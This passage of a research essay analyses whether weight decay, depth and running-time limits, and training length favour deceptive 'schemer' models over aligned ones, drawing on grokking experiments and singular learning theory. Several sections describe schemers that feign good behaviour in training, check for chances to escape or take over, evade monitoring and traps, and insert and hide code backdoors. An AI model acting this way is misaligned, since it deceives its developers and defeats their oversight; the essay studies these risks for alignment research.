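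These results concern only the weights at the global optimum, and Musat does not address whether gradient descent finds them. No training method could find them on every task, because such a method would also give a close estimate of K, which no algorithm can do in general.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training moves towards lower complexity. In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with every weight reduced to its sign. They cut the weight matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and estimated the complexity of each block. Across five network sizes, with 200 runs for each, this estimate followed the training loss more closely than a purely statistical measure did. But the runs differed only in network size and training sample, so they cannot show what stronger weight decay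 does.

### Small circuits in ordinary networks

Ordinary networks do not loop, and for them Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, links the weights to total computation. The paper studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total that passes through the network. It measures computation by circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates that a circuit needs to compute a function to within an error ε. This counts all operations, including those that happen in parallel.

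His argument starts from pruning. Suppose one deletes connections at random and enlarges the survivors to compensate. The output changes little if the deleted weights were small or had little influence on it, which suggests the measure

R(w) = Σ |wᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂wᵢ‖

where the second factor is how strongly the output responds to weight i. A network with a small R can lose all but about R²/ε² of its connections before its output changes by more than ε, so some small circuit computes nearly the same function. Jacot needs a more elaborate version of R for the rigorous proof. He also proves a converse, that one can build a residual network with a small R from a small circuit, provided the function is smooth enough.

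The two bounds do not match, because translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit that fits the data has 1,000 gates, minimising R might yield one with about a million (ignoring constants). The bounds are therefore too loose to distinguish a schemer from a model that does without the schemer's few extra steps of reasoning. The theorem also assumes networks as wide and deep as necessary, and Jacot leaves it to future work to show that gradient descent finds a good solution.

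R also differs from the sum of squared weights, which is what weight decay shrinks. In the earlier network with two weights, weight decay favoured an even split between colour and shape when the two signals were equally strong. R is 1 for the even split and for either pure rule, so minimising R would favour none of them. Musat describes Jacot's result as one about the weight norm, but this is true only for a weighted norm like R. For ordinary weight decay, the speed reading also assumes that shrinking the sum of squares shrinks R.

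If that assumption holds, stronger weight decay favours different solutions in looped and ordinary networks. A looped network stores a repeated instruction once, so the repetitions add nothing to its norm, whereas an ordinary network needs separate weights for them. Jacot similarly writes that small circuits do worse than short programs on tasks where the running time is much larger than the description length. In the worked example with invented numbers, stronger decay would thus help the deceptive model in a looped network, where its eight extra steps add nothing to the norm, but in an ordinary network those steps would increase the norm.

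Language models combine the two designs. A single pass through the layers is an ordinary network, but a model that writes out its reasoning reads its own output back in, which Musat counts as a form of looping. A schemer that worked out its strategy in written reasoning could reuse the same weights at each step, whereas one that did so within a single pass would need separate weights for every step.

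### Smallest norm and largest volume

Adding (α/2)‖w‖² to the loss gives the same best solution as assuming a Gaussian prior on the weights with variance 1/α. Raising α narrows this prior, so on the volume argument each solution's volume has to be measured again under the new prior. Training for large models usually applies decay as a separate step after the gradient update, which, as Musat points out, breaks this equivalence.

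Even where the equivalence holds, the volumes may not change. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies all the outputs by c^κ, where κ is the number of layers, so the same class still has the highest output. Narrowing the bell curve rescales all the weights like this, so every classification rule keeps exactly the same volume. This fits the finding by Mingard and colleagues that the size of the initial weights made almost no difference in ReLU networks, though it mattered a great deal in tanh networks. The volume argument predicts an effect of stronger decay only for some kinds of neuron, and the direction of that effect depends on which solutions gain volume.

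Choosing the solution with the smallest norm also differs from choosing the one with the largest volume. A solution's smallest norm depends only on its lowest-norm weight setting, while its volume depends on all the settings that produce it. Choosing by norm can therefore favour a solution with one very low-norm setting over a solution with a million settings of slightly higher norm.

Musat shows how much the two rules can differ in looped networks. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and keep making the network larger. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed bound falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost every network never produces any output, because a few scattered non-zero weights almost never form a path to the output.

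Small networks that work therefore exist, and the norm theorem is about them, but random draws almost never produce them. Volume and simplicity could still be linked in looped networks. Musat leaves open whether draws with a large norm could still favour short programs, and he did not study draws in which the network's size is also random. The evidence from Valle Pérez and colleagues that simple functions have large volumes came from networks that do not loop.

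### Grokking and the efficiency of circuits

The best experimental evidence on weight decay comes from grokking, the late generalisation that Hubinger cited as a sign of low path dependence. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered it in small transformers, which soon answered every training example correctly but began to answer new ones correctly only after much more training on the same data.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition between two circuits, or parts of a network that each carry out a computation. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the answer by a general rule. Networks learn the memorising circuit faster, but the general one is more efficient, meaning that it gives the right answer a higher score for the same weight norm. Fitting the data more confidently raises the scores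 while decay shrinks the weights, so training gradually shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the general one.

The main task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network was a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that applies weight decay as a separate step. In one run, it got every training example right by step 200, when its weight norm peaked. Its loss on new examples started to fall at about step 3,500, and it generalised well by step 6,000. Earlier researchers had worked out the general rule that such networks learn, which is to turn each number into a rotation, combine the rotations and read off the result.

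This rule needs the same norm however many training examples there are, but a memorising circuit has to store something for each new one. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random answers, so that they could only memorise, and others that relied almost entirely on the rotation rule. To reach a given score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, and the others did not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, and below which decay should favour memorising.

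This led Varma and colleagues to predict an effect they call ungrokking, which would be surprising on most other accounts. They trained networks on all the pairs until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training them on only a small part of the data. Nothing in the smaller set contradicted the rule the networks had learned, but when the set was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The change was sharp around a particular subset size.

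They also predicted that the strength of the decay would not change the critical size, for much the same reason that α drops out of the comparison between solutions that tie. When they varied the decay in the ungrokking runs, the curves of final accuracy against dataset size overlapped almost perfectly. The same was true for most of the other tasks. A supporter of the simplicity argument who expected stronger decay to make networks generalise from fewer examples would have been wrong.

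Stronger decay did affect how long grokking took. Power and colleagues had found that networks take longer to grok as the decay gets weaker. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) explains this with a mathematical model in which the wait after the network has memorised the data is proportional to 1/(learning rate × decay). At the settings Varma and colleagues used, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, a weight that no longer gets any gradient from the data shrinks by about 63% in 1,000 steps. With a tenth of the decay, this would take 10,000 steps.

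The critical size depended on the starting weights. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy, which the researchers had thought might happen when the two circuits were evenly matched. One run reached about 70% on roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that started from a general solution ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification. The path training takes can therefore matter even in a one-layer network on a task with one known rule, which is a reason for caution about the theorems on global optima.

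Grokking can also happen without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their account. They suggest that gradient descent has some other bias with a similar effect, which adds to that of weight decay. This is plausible but harder to test, because they don't say how strong the other bias is. In the experiments in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), networks trained on similar tasks without regularisation tended to stay at the memorising stage indefinitely. In regularised networks, the measured complexity was highest during memorisation and fell as they began to generalise.

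Grokking shows that decay can favour a general rule over a table of answers, but it does little to separate the three arguments, because they plausibly all favour the rule on a large dataset. The rotation rule has a shorter description than a table of thousands of answers, plausibly needs fewer total operations, and may well have a larger volume.

### General solutions with a large norm

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, measured volume directly in one-layer transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 67. They estimated how much of parameter space produces each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their method moves the network through parameter space and pushes it away from combinations it has already visited often. The accumulated push shows the relative size of the region that produces each combination. This took about 6,000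 GPU-hours for their simplest task, so nobody could do the same for a large language model.

On the two tasks the networks could learn, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalised well, but networks trained with AdamW stayed for a long time in the much smaller region that only memorised. No region of smaller volume separated these two regions, which contradicts an earlier theory that the network has to cross a barrier. Zhang and colleagues compare the network to a liquid that cools so quickly it becomes glass, then slowly settles into a more stable state. On a third task, which the networks never learned, the networks in the largest region did not generalise either.

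They then held the weight norm at 30, which mostly removes the delay before networks generalise. General solutions still had the larger volume, but ordinary training now stayed close to the largest region.

Their most direct evidence against a norm-based account came from WanD, a new optimiser that uses the same kind of push to move towards large regions without any weight decay. It reached a general solution for modular addition after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while the weight norm kept growing to about 175. So general solutions with a large norm exist, and a small norm isn't necessary for generalisation.

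This refutes the idea that networks grok only because their norm shrinks into a favourable range. It is weaker evidence against Varma and colleagues, who compare the scores that circuits reach at the same norm, because a network with a large norm may still contain an efficient circuit whose weights have all grown. Zhang and colleagues argue that volume is the better measure of efficiency, because a solution that needs few weights leaves the others free to vary and so has a larger volume. That would explain why small norms and large volumes often go together, and why a solution with a large volume can also have a large norm when an optimiser lets the free weights grow.

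Their volumes also depend on the limits they set on each layer's weights. They needed limits because parameter space is infinite, and they made them wide enough to cover the values that training normally reaches. They tested only one-layer networks on arithmetic, and WanD was sensitive to its settings and unstable near the general solution.

Pakman and colleagues separate volume from norm more cleanly, although they did not set out to study weight decay. Every weight in their sampling experiments is either +1 or −1, so all networks of the same size have the same norm. Gradient descent's advantage over random draws generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. Volume can therefore favour generalisation even when the norm is fixed, but with very little data random draws do worse than gradient descent.

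Other work casts doubt on whether volume explains the timing of grokking. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) treats the results of Zhang and colleagues as support for the volume argument, but points out that their analysis does not describe how the network gets from one region to the other. In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) found that adding random noise equally in all directions did not make networks grok, though one might expect it to help if volume alone drove grokking. They also place the general solution in a sharp basin, where the loss rises steeply as the weights move away. Its volume could still be large, because their measure of sharpness describes only the steepest direction and volume depends on all of them. Their results suggest that a large volume isn't enough unless the optimiser can reach it.

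### What would count against each argument

The predictions in this table concern solutions that fit the training data equally well.

| Argument | Prediction when decay gets stronger | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A looped network learns a program at least as short as before | The network moves to a clearly longer program |
| Speed | An ordinary network learns a solution that needs no more operations in total | The network moves to a solution that needs many more operations |
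| Volume | The outcome follows the volumes under a narrower bell curve, and does not change in a ReLU classifier without constant terms | Training such a classifier reliably settles on a different rule |

Only clear differences count in the first two rows, because the theorems of Musat and Jacot leave a wide margin. Testing the speed argument would also require checking that the stronger decay lowered Jacot's measure, R. If the sum of squares fell but R rose, a solution that needed more computation would be evidence against the link between the sum of squares and R before it was evidence against the speed argument.

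In a looped network, extra steps use no extra weights, so the speed argument yields no prediction based on the weight norm. If training still favoured quick solutions in such a network, something else would have to be the cause, such as a limit on the number of steps. If stronger decay led to a slow, short program rather than a fast, long one, that would support the simplicity argument and count against the claim that decay always favours speed.

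The main difficulty in testing the volume argument is deciding how long to train. Suppose a network keeps memorising without decay and generalises with it. A supporter can reply that the generalising region was larger all along and that the network without decay was only slow to reach it, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret grokking. To make that reply testable, the supporter would have to say beforehand how many steps the network needs at each strength of decay. Supporters of the simplicity argument need to do the same, because they can blame an unfavourable result on training that stopped before the norm reached its minimum. Comparing norms between models trained into good and bad behaviour has the same problem, since a larger norm may only mean that decay has had less time to act.

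## What does a limit on depth or running time favour?

A looped network can repeat a step without using more weights, so weight decay does little to discourage slow solutions. Developers who want fast solutions have to limit running time directly, and they can do so in four ways that people often conflate when they discuss speed.

A hard cap on serial steps excludes every solution that needs more consecutive steps than the network can take, but doesn't change the relative odds of the others. A cap on total operations limits circuit size, so ten neurons in parallel count the same as ten in sequence. A worst-case time penalty grows with the longest time a solution takes on any input. An average-case penalty grows with its average time across inputs, so a long calculation adds little to the penalty if few inputs need it.

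In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes speed in traditional machine learning as more of a hard cap than a soft bias, because a model's size fixes how long it can run. He suggests that chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, might add an average-case bias towards speed, since the best chain is the shortest one that reaches the answer.

### Jumps and gradual shifts

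In the worked example with invented numbers, the internally aligned model needs 20 serial steps, the corrigible model 22 and the deceptive model 30. Suppose each step takes one layer of an ordinary network, so the network cannot take more serial steps than it has layers.

Under the simplicity prior, a depth limit matters only when it rules out the favoured model. The deceptive model has the shortest description, so it is about a trillion times as likely as the corrigible model in any network with 30 layers or more. With 29 layers, the deceptive model no longer fits, and the corrigible model becomes the most likely. Removing more layers makes no difference until the network has fewer than 22, when only the internally aligned model still fits.

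A soft penalty has an effect even when the network has more layers than any solution needs. At c = 6 bits per step, just above the tie at 5, the odds are 256 to 1 against the deceptive model, whether the network has 30 layers or 1,000.

The volume argument has to be recalculated for each depth, because adding layers changes the parameter space. A simple model is to count the ways of assigning a solution's steps to layers. A solution with t steps can use any t of the T layers, provided the steps stay in order, which gives T!/(t!(T − t)!) choices. If the unused layers can hold any weights, every choice adds the same volume. With exactly 30 layers, there is one way to fit the deceptive model's steps and about 5.9 million ways to fit the corrigible model's. The deceptive model's disadvantage shrinks and then reverses as the network gets deeper. The table gives the odds between the deceptive class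 and the corrigible model, assuming the volumes in the worked example are those of a 40-layer network.

| Layers | Simplicity | Speed penalty, c = 6 | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 29 | Corrigible | Corrigible | Corrigible |
| 30 | Deceptive, 10^12 to 1 | Corrigible, 256 to 1 | Corrigible, 1.4 million to 1 |
| 40 | Deceptive, 10^12 to 1 | Corrigible, 256 to 1 | Corrigible, 32 to 1 |
| 50 | Deceptive, 10^12 to 1 | Corrigible, 256 to 1 | Deceptive, 2 to 1 |
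| 60 | Deceptive, 10^12 to 1 | Corrigible, 256 to 1 | Deceptive, 35 to 1 |

In a real network, the unused layers would have to pass the signal on intact. The depth at which the volume ranking reverses (48 layers here) depends heavily on the assumption that they do. The gradual change is more robust because volume depends on how many parameter settings still produce each solution, not only on whether any do.

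These predictions assume that the deceptive model always needs 30 steps. It could perhaps save steps by storing the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights instead of working it out every time. Carlsmith points out that the stored conclusion might then take up extra parameters. Once the stored conclusion was producing the good behaviour, SGD might also keep it and remove the goal that led to it. In the example, the deceptive model has to save eight steps to fit into 22 layers. If each saved step adds fewer than five bits, the deceptive model is still shorter than the corrigible one, so the simplicity prior favours it at every depth from 22 layers up, and there is no jump at 30.

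A cap on total operations might hardly affect the deceptive model. Suppose the corrigible model has 22 steps of a million operations each, and the deceptive model adds eight steps of 10,000 operations each. The deceptive model is then 36% deeper but uses only 0.4% more operations. Developers would have to set the cap within that 0.4% to exclude the deceptive model and still allow the corrigible one.

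Some tasks let a network trade depth for width. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) concerns networks that combine a sequence of elements by a fixed rule, such as modular addition. Combining 1,024 elements one at a time takes 1,023 serial steps. Combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds, although the total is still 1,023 combinations. Earlier theoretical work by Liu and colleagues shows that, for one large family of rules, a wide enough transformer can do this with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. A limit on serial steps can therefore favour a wide solution that does more work in total. *Sequential Group Composition* leaves open when gradient descent favours these shortcuts.

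Whether the penalty applies to worst-case or average-case running time matters just as much. Suppose nine inputs in ten are easy, and the deceptive model skips its strategic reasoning on those and takes 22 steps. Its worst case is still 30 steps, but its average is 22.8. Under a worst-case penalty it ties with the corrigible model at c = 5, as before. Under an average-case penalty they tie when 200 + 22.8c = 240 + 22c, or c = 50, so the penalty must be ten times as strong to produce a tie.

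Hubinger expects roughly this result from an average-case bias, with no deception on easy inputs but possibly some on inputs that need a lot of complex reasoning anyway. This is not very reassuring, since an opportunity to do serious harm may well come up during a hard task. A penalty on the length of written reasoning also applies only to what the model writes, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by doing more of the reasoning inside its layers.

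### How much does scheming cost?

These predictions depend heavily on how much extra reasoning the deceptive model has to do, and the eight extra steps in the example are made up. Carlsmith tries to estimate the real amount. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, which he thinks might be easy. It also has to check whether the time has come to escape or take over, which he thinks is harder when developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it. He compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into crimes. A schemer that waits too long gives humans more time to solve the problem, and one that spends too much effort on checking does worse in training. Some schemers might also undermine their developers early on, for instance by inserting backdoors into code, and would then have to hide what they had done.

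For his estimate, Carlsmith imagines a model with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. Deciding to play along takes at least ten of those steps, or about 0.1% of the computation, and the model doesn't start working towards reward until it has decided. He assumes that a simpler goal saves a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%, which he considers conservative. He finds it strange to expect a 0.0001% saving in parameters to outweigh a 0.1% loss of computation.

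The two percentages are a thousandfold apart, but comparing them assumes that a percentage of computation matters roughly as much as the same percentage of parameters. The 0.1% also depends on the rest of the network being idle during the decision. If the model can work on the task in parallel, or remember its decision from one input to the next, the figure could be far smaller. Carlsmith mentions both possibilities and calls the calculation initial and hazy. He adds that the effects of other choices, such as when developers stop training, could easily outweigh differences this small. His estimate is a reason to think that speed favours non-schemers, but it doesn't show whether training is sensitive enough for this to matter.

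*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous post of April 2022, compares an honest model with two kinds of deceptive model, all of which plan their actions by searching for the best one. The fast deceptive model keeps a usable version of the training goal alongside its own. For each input, it checks whether it has left training, for example by looking for a factorisation of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor during training. It has everything the honest model has plus this check, so it is slightly slower and slightly longer. The slow deceptive model, like Hubinger's, has a very simple goal and works out the rest on each input, so it is shorter than the honest model but takes longer to run.

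Whether the honest model beats the slow deceptive one depends on how heavily steps are weighted relative to bits, which c sets in the worked example. The post argues that storing a fact usually uses fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. Its evidence is that chess programs need exponentially more computing power to match a few years of improvements in programmers' heuristics. That evidence concerns human programmers, not gradient descent, and the author calls the intuition vague. A commenter objected that the post plugs different goals into one neutral search procedure, although nobody knows how to train a model with such a procedure. The author replied that the argument gets stronger if the goal is a collection of heuristics spread through the search, since that would take up more space.

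The post also proposes that developers start with a small number of steps per action, train the model, and raise the number slightly whenever performance is too poor. The internally aligned model needs the fewest steps, so it should be the first to succeed. In the worked example, developers who tried 10, 15 and 20 steps would stop at 20 with the internally aligned model. If they went straight from 15 to 30, all three models would fit within the limit and the simplicity prior would select the deceptive one.

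The increases therefore have to be smaller than the number of extra steps the deceptive model needs. On Carlsmith's numbers that is ten steps out of 10,000, so developers who raised the limit by 1% at a time would probably skip the range in which only honest models fit. The proposal also doesn't help against a model that acquired its goal early in training and then protected it, or against a model whose memory lasts between episodes, because that model could decide once to scheme and spread the computation over everything it does later.

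### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

All of this applies to models that must reason their way to deception at run time. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports the hope that a sharp speed penalty might "squeeze out" the extra thinking that deception needs, and answers it with an argument from Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Hubinger's post takes up a question that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had asked in *Open question*, which was whether the smallest circuit that solves a task could contain a "daemon". A daemon is an agent that predicts well only because good predictors survive, and it may stop predicting well when it no longer has that motive.

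Hubinger builds a task for which the smallest circuit that performs well is deceptive, given two assumptions. Let C be the smallest circuit whose average reward on a set of n tasks, M₁ to Mₙ, is at least α. The first assumption is that C works by machine learning, so for each task it searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it. The second is that this search returns a deceptive policy on at least one of the tasks.

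Now combine the tasks into a single task M. Each episode of M begins in one of the n tasks, chosen at random with equal probability, and follows that task's rules and rewards to the end. The expected reward of any policy π on M is then

V_M(π) = (1/n) · [V₁(π) + … + Vₙ(π)],

which is its average reward on the original set. The smallest circuit that reaches α on M is therefore C, and C behaves deceptively whenever the bad task comes up. The pressure for a small circuit applied to C as a whole and gave C no incentive to look for small or fast policies. If the quickest search is one that looks for simple policies, and simple policies tend to be deceptive, then a limit on the size of C doesn't prevent deception.

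One commenter noticed that the proof uses no facts about deception or search, so it works for any property a circuit might have. It shows that a set of tasks with a deceptive smallest circuit exists exactly when a single such task does. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumptions about C, which another commenter disputed. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anybody could find. It could contain the result of the search and leave out the search.

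Hubinger replied that this stops working with enough tasks. A table of answers grows with every task added, while a learning procedure takes about the same effort for each. His example is finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent. The commenter granted that a table would fail on infinitely many inputs but still expected a collection of good heuristics to beat a search.

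The argument shows that a cap on total operations can't guarantee an honest model if the task itself requires learning, and Hubinger claims no more than that. He leaves open whether penalising running time could be part of a solution. The effect of a cap on serial steps is less clear. A circuit can test many candidate policies in parallel, so a search can be shallow even if it takes an enormous number of operations. A lookup table can also be shallow if its size is unlimited, since two layers of AND and OR gates can store any finite table of answers. Hubinger says in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that almost every prior he has tried to design as a solution favours something like a lookup table, which fits the training data but generalises badly. In practice a speed limit always works together with some bias towards simplicity, and the outcome depends on how the two trade off.

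### Experiments on depth and shared layers

The best evidence that a network's layout affects which algorithm it learns comes from small transformers trained on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) taught 8-layer transformers single facts, like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", along with some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them. They then tested the networks on conclusions they had not seen. The networks learned to combine facts only by grokking, which means they began to generalise long after they had fit the training data.

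Wang and colleagues identified the algorithm by causal tracing. They replaced one internal state of the network with the state from a run on a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. The network used a serial method. It had looked up Michelle by layer 5, and it looked up her year of birth in layers 5 to 8. It therefore needed a second copy, in its upper layers, of any fact used in the later step. The training data contained nine conclusions for every fact, so memorising means storing ten items per fact. The serial method is a general solution that stores at most two, so it is still much shorter.

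But training did not push the network to make that second copy for facts it had seen only on their own, and its accuracy on conclusions from those facts stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps. When the task was instead to compare attributes, such as two people's ages, the network looked up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each. It also correctly compared facts that had never appeared in a training comparison.

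A looped network doesn't need the second copy, because it reuses the same weights on each pass. Wang and colleagues found that a version with shared layers did better on the combinations that the ordinary network had failed, but this result concerns accuracy and doesn't show which algorithm the network used.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that share their layers, trained on the same kind of data with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. They used the logit lens to read off which entity an intermediate state represented. In some runs, every correct answer about a new combination went through the right intermediate entity, such as Michelle. When they added training examples that used the held-out facts only in the later step, the network still reached high accuracy on new combinations, but without recovering the intermediate entity.

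The logit lens can miss information that a network stores in an unusual form, but a further experiment supports the conclusion that the two kinds of network work differently. After training on 2,000 new facts, networks that used the intermediate entity could immediately draw conclusions in which a new fact came first, but not those in which it came second. The other networks memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. However, He et al. changed the training data and did not test the same looped network with more or fewer steps.

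*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) varies depth directly and reports that two-layer transformers learned several number-sequence rules faster than one-layer transformers. The two-layer models also developed an internal signal for which rule was in force. Simple probes could read this signal, which did not appear at the places probed in one-layer models. Some networks predicted correctly by using algebraic shortcuts or equivalent formulas, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that a network learned the intended rule.

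*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) goes further in identifying the algorithm. It compares shallow and deep transformers that are allowed to extract the same total amount of information from their context. A shallow one has to choose everything it extracts at once, like a doctor who orders all the tests at the first appointment. A deep one can use what it found at one layer to decide what to look for at the next. Patching internal states showed that deep networks learn this adaptive strategy. Depth helped only when an early result changed what was worth looking for later, so a limit on serial steps need not change the outcome on tasks where everything can be looked up in parallel. A schemer's reasoning is plausibly sequential, since what it should do depends on what it has concluded about training.

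The number of layers is also a poor measure of how many steps a network uses. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares trained transformers with a theoretical network that carries out a known seven-step calculation. Transformers of different depths showed much the same pattern across their layers, stretched to fit the number of layers. According to the paper, predictions would suffer below some minimum depth. This fits a depth threshold, but the evidence is limited to the similarity between layers and the quality of predictions. It doesn't establish the full algorithm or show which solution takes over below the minimum.

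*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found something similar in large language models by measuring how much each layer influences later ones. The computation did not get deeper when a question required more reasoning steps, and deeper models seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers in smaller steps. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) treats the depth a network uses as a result of training. In seven models, pairs of layers with more similar representations tended to do less of the computation that requires both layers.

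If models usually spread a calculation across the available layers, removing a few layers may only compress it, and the jump expected from the simplicity argument would come at a much smaller depth than the layer count suggests. It would also be harder to tell whether Carlsmith's ten steps would crowd out useful work or just make the rest of the computation slightly coarser.

Changing a network's depth can change its inductive bias as well as its cap on serial steps. Consider a network of L layers that only multiply by matrices, trained with weight decay. The smallest sum of squared weights that multiplies one direction by s is L · s^(2/L), which the network reaches when each layer multiplies by s^(1/L). Compare a solution that multiplies one direction by 3 with another that multiplies two directions by 1 each. With one layer, the sums are 9 and 2, so weight decay favours the second solution.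 With three layers, they are about 6.2 and 6. With four, they are about 6.9 and 8, so weight decay favours the first solution. Deeper networks of this kind favour solutions of low rank, meaning those that use few independent directions. Both solutions are available at every depth, so an experimenter who sees a network switch solutions when it gains a layer can't attribute the switch to the cap on serial steps without ruling out this effect.

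## What does longer training favour?

Developers can train longer by running more steps on the same examples or by adding new ones. New examples can distinguish between two solutions that fit the old ones equally well. More steps on the old examples only give any existing bias in training more time to take effect. The three arguments therefore make different predictions for the two changes, although many experiments make both at once by using fresh examples at every step.

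### More steps on the same examples

Neither the simplicity prior nor the volume measure depends on the number of training steps, so a solution's probability is the same after a thousand steps as after a million. Supporters of these arguments have to assume that the probabilities describe where training ends up and that extra steps bring the network closer to it.

If training has low path dependence and favours the shortest solution, every run should move towards the same solution. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger imagines a network with so many parameters that training can reach essentially every solution with minimal loss. In this scenario, training ends at the simplest of them.

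The volume argument predicts more variety between runs than the simplicity argument does. In the worked example with invented numbers, the corrigible model has 32 times the volume of the whole deceptive class, so about one run in 33 should end with a deceptive model. All 2^45 long-term goals have the same volume, so two deceptive runs would almost certainly have different goals, whereas on the simplicity argument they would have the same one.

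The speed argument makes predictions about longer training only if training penalises running time, because longer training doesn't change a network's number of layers. If developers subtract reward for each step of written reasoning, longer training should bring the network closer to the solution with the best balance of length and serial steps.

If path dependence is high, goals formed early should persist, so runs that diverge early should stay different. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes reinforcement learning, where the same setup can learn a task in one run and almost nothing in the next. Disagreement between runs doesn't distinguish path dependence from volume, since both predict it. A better test would be to copy a half-trained network many times and continue training each copy on different random batches. If path dependence is high, copies of the same network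 should mostly end up alike. If only volume matters, about one copy in 33 should be deceptive, whichever network was copied.

### More data and the learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the choice between solutions changes with the number of examples, n. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every weight setting and updates it on the data. Leaving out smaller terms, the cost of a solution is

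F = nℓ + μ log n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss per example, μ is its learning coefficient and log is the natural logarithm. The learner gives the region of weight settings around a solution a probability proportional to e^(−F), so the solution with the lowest cost wins.

The learning coefficient, μ, measures how fast a solution's volume shrinks as the learner tolerates less extra loss. The share of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as ε^μ. With n examples, the learner can detect differences in loss of about 1/n, so a share of about n^(−μ) remains, and the negative logarithm of that share is μ log n. In a textbook model with d parameters, where every change to the parameters changes the output, μ is d/2. A neural network usually has a smaller μ because many changes to its weights don't affect the output.

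*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with the function a²b², where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, whereas a² + b² is zero only at the centre. About 0.8% of the square gives a value below one in a million for a²b², compared with about 0.00008% for a² + b². The learning coefficient is ½ for a²b² and 1 for a² + b².

The learning coefficient links volume to a notion of simplicity. *Patterning* (2026) treats it as the measure of a solution's complexity, which decides between solutions with equal loss. Kolmogorov complexity (K) differs from the learning coefficient because it doesn't depend on the network.

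In an invented example, a rough solution has a loss of 0.11 and a learning coefficient of 20, while an accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 100. The table gives the free energy of each.

| Examples | Rough solution | Accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 248 | 791 |
| 10,000 | 1,284 | 1,921 |
| 91,400 | 10,282 | 10,282 |
| 1,000,000 | 110,276 | 101,382 |

The two solutions are equally likely at about 91,400 examples. A thousand examples later, the odds are about 9,000 to 1 in favour of the accurate solution. If the gap in loss were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the switch would come at about 195,000 examples.

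If the two losses are equal, the solution with the lower coefficient is favoured at every n, and its advantage grows with n. With a difference of 1 between the coefficients, ten times as much data multiplies the odds in its favour by ten. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which data cannot change the odds between solutions that fit perfectly. The region around each solution also contains settings that almost fit, and new data rule out more of them around the solution with the higher coefficient. Hubinger assumes that his three classes of model do equally well in training, so on this theory more data would only strengthen whichever class already had the advantage.

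*Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes an encouraging result that Chen and colleagues found in a very small network. The learning coefficient rose as loss fell, both when a Bayesian learner received more examples and when SGD took more steps on a fixed dataset. Researchers have therefore often treated training steps as a stand-in for n, the number of examples, although the formula has no term for steps.

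### From colour to shape to watermark

The minimum description length principle gives a simpler version of the same trade-off. It prefers the model that minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model and the data together. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the part of this total that depends on the model as

cost = L + N · D

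where L is the number of bits that describe the model, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits each label costs because the model predicts imperfectly. An accurate model that needs 5,000 more bits than a rough one but saves 0.1 bits per label has the lower cost once there are more than 50,000 labels.

The experiments tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. The digit's shape was the reliable clue, and its colour was an easier one that was often right. In some experiments, a pattern of dots along the edge of the picture, called a watermark, predicted the label better than the shape did. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise a bank of arbitrary patterns.

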